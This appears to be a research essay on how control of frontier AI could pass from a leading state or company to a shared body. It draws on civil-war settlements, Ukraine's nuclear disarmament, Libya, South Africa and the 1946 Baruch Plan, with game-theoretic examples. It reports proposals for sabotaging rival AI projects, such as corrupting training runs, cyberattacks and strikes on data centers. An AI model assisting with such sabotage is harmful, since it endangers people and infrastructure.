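The guarantees varied widely. In Sudan, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia only gave his word that returning rebels would be safe. In Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, and in Lebanon in 1958 the United States stationed about 14,000. Weak guarantees were enough where the treaty gave each side a lot of protection. The Sudanese agreement, for example, divided the southern command of the new army equally between northerners and southerners.

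The two settlements without a guarantor, in Colombia and Yemen, fit the theory fairly well. Neither war involved organized partisan armies that the sides would have had to disband, so neither side had to be defenseless for a time.

Walter later expanded the study in a book, *Committing to Peace*, which covers civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. She found that 62% of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of these. One would expect this if the main obstacle was fear of what would happen after disarmament. The book also gives more weight to power-sharing, because the settlements that lasted usually combined an outside guarantee with specific political, military or territorial rights for each side.

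To test whether foreign powers offer guarantees mainly where peace is already likely, Walter looked only at the 17 wars with serious negotiations. The correlation between guarantees and settlement fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.78. She also found that security arrangements were usually the last and hardest issue in individual talks. In Uganda in 1985, the government and the rebels had already agreed to share power and create a joint army. Britain and Canada then declined to join a peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the agreement.

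This answers only part of the objection, because guarantors may also pick the easier cases among the wars where the sides are talking. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, argues that guarantors are more likely to step in when they think both sides already want a settlement. The sample is also very small, with only six guaranteed settlements. If such settlements succeeded only 60% of the time, all six would succeed by chance about one time in twenty.

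Some of the successes look weaker over a longer period. Walter counts Lebanon in 1976, where Syria sent 30,000 troops, as a settlement, but most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. The Lebanese could not make their guarantor leave, and Syrian forces stayed until 2005. Sudan's agreement easily passed the five-year test, but Nimeiri broke it in 1983, eight years after Haile Selassie died. Zimbabwe's new constitution reserved a fifth of the seats in the lower house for whites. Parliament abolished those seats in 1987, and from 2000 the government seized most white-owned farms. The British-led force had left in 1980, after doing its job of getting both armies safely through the transition.

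Later research has supported the basic link. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed many statistical studies and found a strong relationship between peacekeepers and peace, despite well-known problems with the evidence. Walter's original view that the guarantor has to threaten force is less certain. Between 1989 and 2012, the risk of renewed war was lower where UN missions tied political, economic or legal rewards to compliance, whether or not the missions had a mandate to use military coercion.

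Walter's original conditions for a credible guarantor include a stake of its own in the agreement and enough military strength to punish either side. Once a receiving body has the strongest AI, perhaps nobody outside it will be strong enough to punish it. If a guarantor can use rewards instead of punishment, a weaker outsider might serve, provided that it controls something the body still needs, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

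### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, which it later gave up. American aid helped dismantle 176 intercontinental missile complexes and 44 bombers and move about 2,000 strategic warheads to Russia, which took them apart (Budjeryn and Bunn, 2020, *Budapest Memorandum at 25*).

Ukraine had the warheads on its soil but could not launch them, because Moscow kept operational control. Its position was roughly that of a country hosting a data center full of encrypted models for which a foreign company holds the keys. Ukraine might eventually have gained control, however. By mid-1993, many of the units guarding the warheads had sworn allegiance to Ukraine, and there were reports that the country was trying to take over the control systems. Budjeryn and Bunn judge that Ukraine could have developed the missing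 parts of a weapons program in a relatively short time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), which reports on research by the legal scholar George Bogden, estimates that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to break the Russian codes and gain full control.

Ukrainian negotiators saw the commitment problem and pushed for legally binding guarantees from the United States, which refused to take on a new obligation. When Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it instead received the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994). Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek immediate help from the Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression "in which nuclear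 weapons are used". For any other breach, the text required them only to consult.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States and Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed the resolution. They also called the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum provides for, but Russia did not attend. By early 2020 the war in eastern Ukraine had killed about 13,000 people, and in 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Russia, which had received Ukraine's warheads, was now the attacker and could also block the Security Council, which was supposed to respond.

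Ukraine did receive the parts of the deal that others could deliver at the time. The United States paid for much of the dismantling and for housing for nuclear officers who had lost their jobs. Russia, with American backing, supplied fuel for Ukraine's power plants to compensate for the uranium in the warheads. The promises of future restraint failed. A leader in AI might conclude that it should collect as much of its compensation as possible before it hands over the weights.

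Ukraine agreed even though it knew that the assurances were weak, which is awkward for the theory. Its alternative was bad, because keeping the weapons could have made it an international pariah at a time when it was poor and wanted to join the European democracies. Its immediate loss of power was also fairly small, because it could not yet use the arsenal. Ash Carter, who worked on the policy in the 1990s and later became US defense secretary, said in 2019 that Ukraine had made the right choice. But he had some reason to defend a policy that was partly his own, and he was speaking before the 2022 invasion. It is impossible to know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been safer, because Russia or the United States might have acted earlier to stop it.

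### Libya and South Africa

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but was years away from a working nuclear weapon. American planes flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents out of the country the following month. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

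An uprising began in Libya in 2011, and the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed the army of the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it.

There is little evidence for a plan of that kind. Western governments acted because of the uprising, and by then both the United States and Britain had new leaders. France, one of the strongest supporters of the intervention, had not negotiated the deal. Libya is a better example of a type shift than of deliberate deception, though the outcome for Gaddafi was the same. It is also a poor test of what nuclear weapons are worth, because Libya never had any. The 2003 agreement also did not commit anyone to keep Gaddafi in power.

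No country attacked South Africa after it gave up its nuclear weapons. It had secretly built six bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993. But South Africa disarmed without a deal, so it was not relying on anyone's promise. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white government may not have wanted to leave the bombs to its successors. South Africa also destroyed the weapons itself, so no rival gained them.

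The same government's surrender of power in 1994 is closer to a handoff. The white minority gave up control of the state, including the army, to a majority it had oppressed for decades. The interim constitution gave the larger parties a right to cabinet seats for five years and created a court that could reject the permanent constitution. The court rejected the first text in 1996, then approved a revised one. De Klerk's National Party left the cabinet that year, and its successor dissolved in 2005. White South Africans largely kept their property. The new government needed their taxes, skills and investment, so it would have hurt itself by harming them. This suggests that the people behind a leader can fare quite well after a handoff even if their organization disappears, which may be relevant to an AI company's shareholders and staff.

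### How closely the cases resemble an AI handoff

These cases are a biased sample, since people remember Ukraine and Libya because they ended badly. Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited Soviet warheads, sent them all to Russia by 1996 and received similar assurances, and no one has invaded either country. Lists of broken promises also rarely include actors who refused to disarm because they expected betrayal. Walter included wars without any negotiations for this reason, since some of those fighters may have avoided talks because they thought no promise would hold.

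The timing also makes it hard to say what caused what. Russia attacked Ukraine 20 years after the Budapest Memorandum, and NATO intervened in Libya more than seven years after the 2003 announcement. Much else had changed in both cases.

An AI handoff would be more dangerous than any of these cases in one respect, because the receiving body would gain the former leader's whole advantage. Russia already had a huge arsenal, so 2,000 more warheads to dismantle did not make it noticeably stronger. The United States gained almost nothing from Libya's centrifuges. Civil wars come closer to an AI handoff, since the winner of the transition gets the country's only army.

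In other respects the leader would be much safer than Ukraine or Libya. Both were far weaker than the countries they dealt with, even before they disarmed, whereas the United States would still have nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest economies. Their cases are therefore a better guide to what might happen to a smaller AI power, or to a company facing its own government, than to a superpower. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy is a closer precedent for a superpower.

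## Why do leaders and laggards disagree about when control should pass?

A leader and a laggard can both want a handoff and still disagree about when it should happen. The leader has reason to wait until the receiving body has safeguards that would protect a former leader, and these may take years to build. Laggards have reason to hurry because their bargaining power comes from threats that get harder to carry out as the leader pulls ahead, such as sabotaging its data centers, withholding parts it needs or overtaking it.

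A handoff would therefore suit both sides at any time after the leader feels safe handing over control and before laggards lose the leverage to insist on it. If laggards would lose that leverage before the leader feels safe, no time suits both, even though both would prefer a handoff to a contest.

### An invented timeline

Powell's condition lets us calculate both dates for a made-up case, although Powell did not write about AI handoffs. As before, frontier AI is worth 1 a year, the whole stream is worth 10, and a contest would destroy 20% of that value. The laggard's chance of winning a contest falls from 0.50 in year 1 to 0.48 in year 2 and 0.45 in year 3. In year 4 the leader makes a breakthrough, and the laggard's chance drops to 0.05.

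Meanwhile, negotiators and engineers are building safeguards for a former leader. In year 1 there are none, so a leader that handed over control then could not count on any share of later benefits. That share rises by 15 percentage points with each year the leader waits. The receiving body can also give the former leader all of the first year's benefit.

| Year | Laggard: value of a contest now | Laggard: most it could get by waiting | Leader: value of a contest now | Leader: most it could count on from a handoff |
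|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The laggard will wait for control only until year 3. A contest that year is worth 3.6 to it, while waiting is worth at most 3.2. A year later, a contest would be worth only 0.4, so the laggard could no longer threaten much. The leader can't safely hand over control until year 6, three years after the laggard's deadline, so the laggard starts a contest in year 3 that destroys 2 of the total value of 10.

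Fairly small changes would prevent this. If the safeguards covered 38% of later benefits in year 3 instead of 30%, a handoff that year would suit both sides. If the laggard's chance fell by 0.1 a year for four years instead of all at once, the laggard could wait, and a handoff in year 5 would work. Building safeguards faster and slowing AI progress can therefore serve the same purpose.

Delay also makes the leader harder to satisfy, because its alternative to a deal improves as its lead grows. In year 1 it would need safeguards covering 33% of later benefits, and after the breakthrough it would need 73%. If the breakthrough also let it win a contest with only 2% of the value destroyed, it would need 92%. A leader that postpones the handoff until it feels safe may therefore never reach that point, or may lose its reason to make a deal.

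A company and its own government should find it easier to agree on when control should pass, because the government keeps its courts and police however good the company's models become. The government faces a deadline for taking control only if the company's AI could help the company resist those courts and police, or if officials fail to notice how far ahead the company is.

### Why laggards doubt a promise to share later

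The leader could offer to finish the breakthrough first and share control afterwards. In the example, the laggard would wait in year 3 if it could count on 29% of the benefits from year 4 on. But by then the leader would have a 95% chance of winning a contest and no reason to concede more than 24%. It might offer as little as 4%, which is all the laggard could get by fighting.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". A promise to share control is a much larger commitment, so it should be at least as hard to believe.

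One difficulty is the power shift problem, in which penalties that would deter an actor today no longer deter it once it is far stronger. Forfeiting $100 billion would hurt any government now, but it might mean little to one whose economy AI had made many times larger. The other is the type shift problem, in which an actor's intentions change, and a leader's can change as easily as those of the body that would receive control. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has ever held the power a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so a record of restraint in ordinary times is weak evidence of what a person would do with it.

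Rivals may also hold a state responsible for what its companies can do. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced AI awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Rivals may therefore give little weight to a company's promise to share unless its government makes the same promise.

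### Four costly signals

A costly signal is an action that burdens the sender enough to reveal something about its intentions or to change its incentives. Patell and Guest take four kinds from the political scientist Quek and test each in a simple game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the laggard does not. The leader sends a signal of size *m*. The laggard then either starts a preventive conflict, in which each side loses *c*, or waits. If it waits, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If the leader exploits it, an aggressive leader gains *V*<sub>D</sub>, a restrained one gains nothing extra, and the laggard loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. For illustration, let *c* be 10 and both *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> be 100.

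**Tying hands** means accepting a penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader will make the promise because it prevents an attack. If the penalty *m* is 40 and breaking the promise is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> = 100, the leader later breaks it and still gains 60. Since both types of leader make the same promise, the laggard can't tell from it which type it faces. The signal therefore works only if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>, so that even an aggressive leader keeps the promise.

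There is one exception, because an aggressive leader may fear that a rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If the loss it expects from this, *r*, is at least 10 and the penalty is at least 110, an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than make a promise it would have to keep. Only a restrained leader then makes the promise, so the laggard can believe it.

In practice, the penalty is usually damage to the leader's reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments punish a cheater by treating it worse in later dealings, which a dominant state might hardly notice. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a government may prefer being an admired leader to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself.

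Laws could raise the penalty for breaking the promise a little. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a bigger role in decisions to use force, so that a president who broke the promise would also have to defy Congress. The wording would need care, because existing definitions of conflict might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for such weapons could also convince rivals that the weapons were close.

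**Sunk costs** are expenses that the leader pays upfront, whatever it does later. The standard example is mobilizing troops, which costs money even if no war follows. Mobilizing can show that a state is willing to fight, but sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a conflict that costs it 10. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because it would also gain 100 from dominance. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

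**Installment costs** also fall due whatever the leader does, but the leader pays them later. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A leader's spending on research to make its models follow rules would fall into both groups, and it would prove even less if the leader had planned the research anyway.

**Reducible costs** are expenses that the leader pays up front and can recover through later behavior. For example, a state that wants to look ready for war can build bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if war comes. A leader that wants to show restraint would instead need to recover the cost by keeping its word, as it would if it placed assets in escrow with a third party. As with tying hands, *m* must be at least *V*<sub>D</sub>. The advantage is that the penalty is material, so it does not depend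 on voters or foreign governments being angry enough. The power shift problem remains, because few assets today are worth as much as dominance might be worth later.

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make breaking the promise impossible or very hard, rather than just bad for whoever breaks it. They think these are more speculative, partly because nobody can yet make AI systems refuse harmful requests reliably.

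### When weaker assurances are enough

So far the laggard has assumed that the leader will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about laggards that have the doubts described earlier, including about whether a lead would last. Their appendix adds a probability *p* that a restrained leader will have become aggressive by the time it has the advantage. By waiting, the laggard then loses *pV*<sub>B</sub> on average, so it holds back as long as *p* is no more than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. With the figures above, the laggard can tolerate a risk of up to 10%.

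The same threshold can also apply when the laggard has other doubts. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader would get one in that case, and a 50% chance that the leader would then abuse it. The combined risk is 15%, which is above the threshold. If diplomacy, new laws and the appointment of cautious officials reduce the chance of abuse to 30%, the combined risk falls to 9% and the laggard has no reason to attack. The same measures would not deter a laggard that was sure a decisive advantage was possible and that the leader would get it, because it would still face a risk of 30%.

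A laggard will tolerate less risk if it can attack with little loss to itself. If it could stop the leader through sabotage at a loss of only 1, it would tolerate a risk of at most 1%. But sabotage often fails, and if it had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold would be back at 10%.

This finding is about survival, and a laggard can feel safe from destruction and still expect to have no say over frontier AI for decades. These measures may therefore do more to prevent war than to bring about a handoff. They could still help indirectly, because a laggard that feels safer can wait longer, giving both sides more time to build the safeguards the leader wants.

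### Sabotage as an alternative to waiting

A laggard that does not trust the leader can try to stop it while there is time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to do this. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would disable the project. They could secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb data centers. If every state expected this, none would try, and no sabotage would be needed.

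*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against critics and argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It also says that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this claim ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. MAIM addresses the commitment problem by replacing the leader's promise with the laggard's ability to do damage. In the timeline above, an effective threat of sabotage would prevent the year 4 breakthrough and so remove the laggard's deadline.

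This works only while the leader's project is easy to damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A laggard that sees the leader moving its data centers underground also has a reason to act before the work is finished.

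Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, and a state might reach superintelligence before anyone strikes and use it to block the attack. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly be preparing one.

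His objections to MAIM seem strongest when the attacks are large and open. A laggard may not need to destroy hundreds of targets to delay one training run by a few months. But such a delay only postpones the laggard's deadline, and the laggard would have to repeat the sabotage for as long as the leader kept trying.

### Would a laggard go to war?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing implies a serious risk of war. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals should regard another state's project as a threat to their existence. They would have to attack before it was finished, because a decisive advantage would leave them unable to deter the owner afterwards. A rival might gamble that a limited strike with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons would not lead to full nuclear retaliation. The leader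 could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves.

Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage only for the sake of argument. They say that people who use this assumption to justify racing should also accept what it implies about war.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, are more skeptical. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the pressures that lead to preventive war and applied it to AGI. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival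 from getting one.

In the second finding, the leader is the more likely attacker, which fits Powell's theory. A leader that has AGI and expects others to catch up is the side whose power is about to decline. The belief that a lead is temporary can therefore give laggards a reason to be patient while giving the leader a reason to use its advantage before it disappears. A laggard that waits too long could lose its leverage and become a target.

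In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues give reasons for both views. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

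Disbelief may not prevent an attack for long, because each new generation of models gives governments more reason to take superintelligence seriously. The difficulty of a successful attack is a more lasting obstacle. But if laggards that want a handoff are unlikely to attack because they would fail, the leader has less reason to offer them anything, and their last date may already have passed. They would then have to rely on other leverage, such as trade or the supply of chipmaking equipment.

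Some laggards may not feel they have a deadline. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, collect what it can through espionage and then try to put the technology to better use. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that most reports on Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition in which no moment of serious disadvantage was approaching. Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. If so, the timing conflict is less urgent than the invented timeline implies. It could quickly become urgent if Chinese officials changed their minds, which is why Mueller warns American leaders against exaggerating AGI's military potential. He notes that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

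### How a leader's defenses change the deadline

Several RAND authors would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI programs, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

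These defenses would make a preventive attack less tempting, but they would also remove leverage that laggards might use to get a handoff. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximize both protection, which discourages attacks, and vulnerability, which reassures rivals. He cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example of how desperation can lead a state into a disastrous war. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has many backups and is mostly privately owned.

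The order of these steps could therefore matter a great deal. If a leader strengthens its defenses before offering laggards anything they can rely on, it brings their deadline forward. It could reduce that danger by first agreeing on the terms of a handoff, while laggards can still hurt it if it backs out.

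## What does the failed 1946 plan to internationalize atomic energy show?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Under its proposal, an international authority that included the Soviet Union would have taken over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States was the leader, though it expected to lose its monopoly, and the Soviet Union was the laggard. They negotiated in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-country body that the General Assembly had created that January. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They consider it a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously thought about giving it up.

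### A transfer in stages

The American offer grew out of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department released in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and several other consultants wrote most of it. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the system collapsed. Seizing a plant would alert other countries, and the consultants thought the government that seized it would then need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat.

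The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the United States did, so a handover would speed up a loss that was already coming. They divided the American advantage into knowledge and physical facilities. The United States would share its knowledge gradually, starting with the theory that delegates needed to understand the proposals and adding more each time the Authority began work in a new field. It could keep its weapons research secret until a late stage.

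Facilities would follow a separate schedule, which the consultants left to negotiation. The Authority would first gain control of raw materials, which would not affect the American bomb plants, the Los Alamos laboratory or the bomb stockpile. Such facilities would remain on American soil throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

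The consultants had not planned to write about stages in any detail, but the committee that supervised them insisted on it, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the United States gave up its bombs in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages to show what would happen to Americans if another country cheated them. The consultants worried that open distrust would put other countries off, but they agreed to add the section because otherwise someone else would have written it.

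Carrying out the plan in stages made it safer for the United States but riskier for the Soviet Union, which would have to open up its territory in return for a promise. Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, acknowledged privately that the United States would not give everything away on the day it agreed to the plan, but would promise to do so.

### Baruch's version and the "hidden veto"

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, and Baruch changed it before presenting it on June 14, 1946. He left mining and refining to private industry and added penalties. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. In a passage that the Australian delegate Evatt sent to his government (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*), Baruch said the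 United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority full information about producing atomic energy only after a system of control and punishment was working.

The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would have learned Soviet secrets before giving up much itself, and could then have abandoned the plan with little loss. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

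Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this sequence to Baruch, but the March report already put raw materials first, because the Authority could not be sure that nobody was building bombs in secret until it knew where the uranium was. Any plan that starts by locating materials and ends with disarmament will give the leader a similar option to back out. Baruch made this harder to accept by also demanding penalties and offering no date for disarmament. Truman did not want to hurry either, and wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

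The negotiators spent much of their time on the ban on vetoes, although several people on the American side thought it was worth little. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a major power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war without the Council's approval. General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, said that using force against a great power would mean war, whether that power resisted by fighting or by casting a veto. The United States was asking for a ban that it had refused to accept more generally. When it helped draft the UN Charter, it had insisted that the Security Council must not send American forces into action without American consent.

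### Gromyko's plan

On June 19, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had within three months after it took effect. One UN committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, and another would make sure countries kept to the treaty. Both would be under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept its veto.

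| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First major step | International control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Once control and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for violations | Not specified | Swift penalties, up to war | Left to each country's own laws |
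| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Does not apply to punishment | Applies to all atomic matters |

In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the talks were ending, the sociologist Shils complained that the Soviet delegates wanted the Americans to give up their bombs, their one bargaining instrument, immediately and offered nothing in return. The delegates acknowledged that nobody could guarantee a second agreement, on inspection, once the bombs were gone. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb program, they also argued that fair talks were impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to pressure other countries into accepting its plan.

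An example with invented numbers shows how the order of steps could prevent a deal that both sides wanted. Suppose each side values a completed system of control at 0.50. Failed talks are worth 0.45 to the United States and 0.40 to the Soviet Union, and being cheated after moving first is worth 0.20 to either side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union moves first. It should accept only if it sees at least a 67% chance that the United States will finish the process, since (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.67. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States moves first and should accept only if it sees at least an 83% chance that the Soviet Union will finish. If each side thinks the other has a 60% chance of finishing, both plans fail.

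The two countries had traded concessions on these issues once before. At a conference in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet Union agreed that the future Commission would work in stages, mainly because the West agreed in return to tie it closely to the Security Council. But that trade concerned only how the Commission would work, so neither side had to give up anything it needed for its defense.

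### What Soviet leaders wanted and feared

Some of the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, are now public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary by the historian David Holloway, focuses on those from the last three months of 1946. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely and worked on the exact wording of resolutions, but Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb. In the meantime he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative.

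On October 29, Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else."

Soviet leaders did change their position on inspection. On October 12, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On November 7, Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, because the Americans were criticizing them for leaving it out. Stalin agreed two days later. This may have been a real concession, or just a better answer to American criticism. Under the detailed proposals that the Soviet Union presented in June 1947, inspectors would normally have visited only the plants that governments declared,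 so they would have been unlikely to find a secret one.

A reversal in early 1947 suggests that Soviet leaders objected mainly to international control of their own industry. In February, Gromyko proposed that an international body should inspect, supervise and manage existing atomic plants as soon as a treaty took effect. In practice, this would have meant the American plants. In March, presumably after receiving new instructions, he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and described it as an attempt by American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy.

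Soviet leaders had reasons to fear the American plan even if Truman was sincere. Skobel'tsyn thought any international control organization would probably be American in practice, and the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN. Inspections could also have helped an attacker. Several American generals favored a preventive war before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten one. An attack would have been difficult, partly because the Americans had very few bombs and did not know where to aim them. A survey of Soviet mines and plants could have given them a list of targets, which they would still have had if the agreement collapsed.

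### The vote in December 1946

The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan at 3:27 p.m. on December 30, according to a newspaper report from the time (Kihss 1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, originally a story for the New York Herald Tribune). Ten countries voted in favor, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe instead place the final vote in the Security Council, and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, writes that the Commission approved the plan on December 31. December 31 was the deadline for sending the result to the Security Council and is the date on the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

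The Commission decided by majority vote, so the two abstentions could not block its decisions. The Soviet veto applied only in the Security Council, which left the dispute unresolved and returned it to the Commission in March 1947.

Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan and thought the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left. But the Commission's report listed the transition to international control among the important questions members had discussed only in broad outline. Ten countries had therefore endorsed the plan before anyone had settled when the United States would give up its bombs. The Commission's final report, in May 1948, repeated the 1946 wording on the stages of the transition.

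### Was it a commitment problem?

It is unclear whether there was any deal in 1946 that both sides would have preferred to a contest.

Many American officials were not very worried about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead for years. Baruch thought the United States could insist on its terms, since "we've got it and they haven't". Some officials might have been alarmed if the Soviet Union had said yes. Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who argued that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". Bechhoefer thought this might explain why American negotiators never spelled out the plan's stages.

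Stalin may not have wanted a deal either. He does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and he expected to catch up. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, which suggests that Stalin would have refused even a credible American promise. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so Stalin may have refused partly because of a commitment problem: he didn't believe the promise. One recollection from so long afterwards is not enough to tell which reason mattered more.

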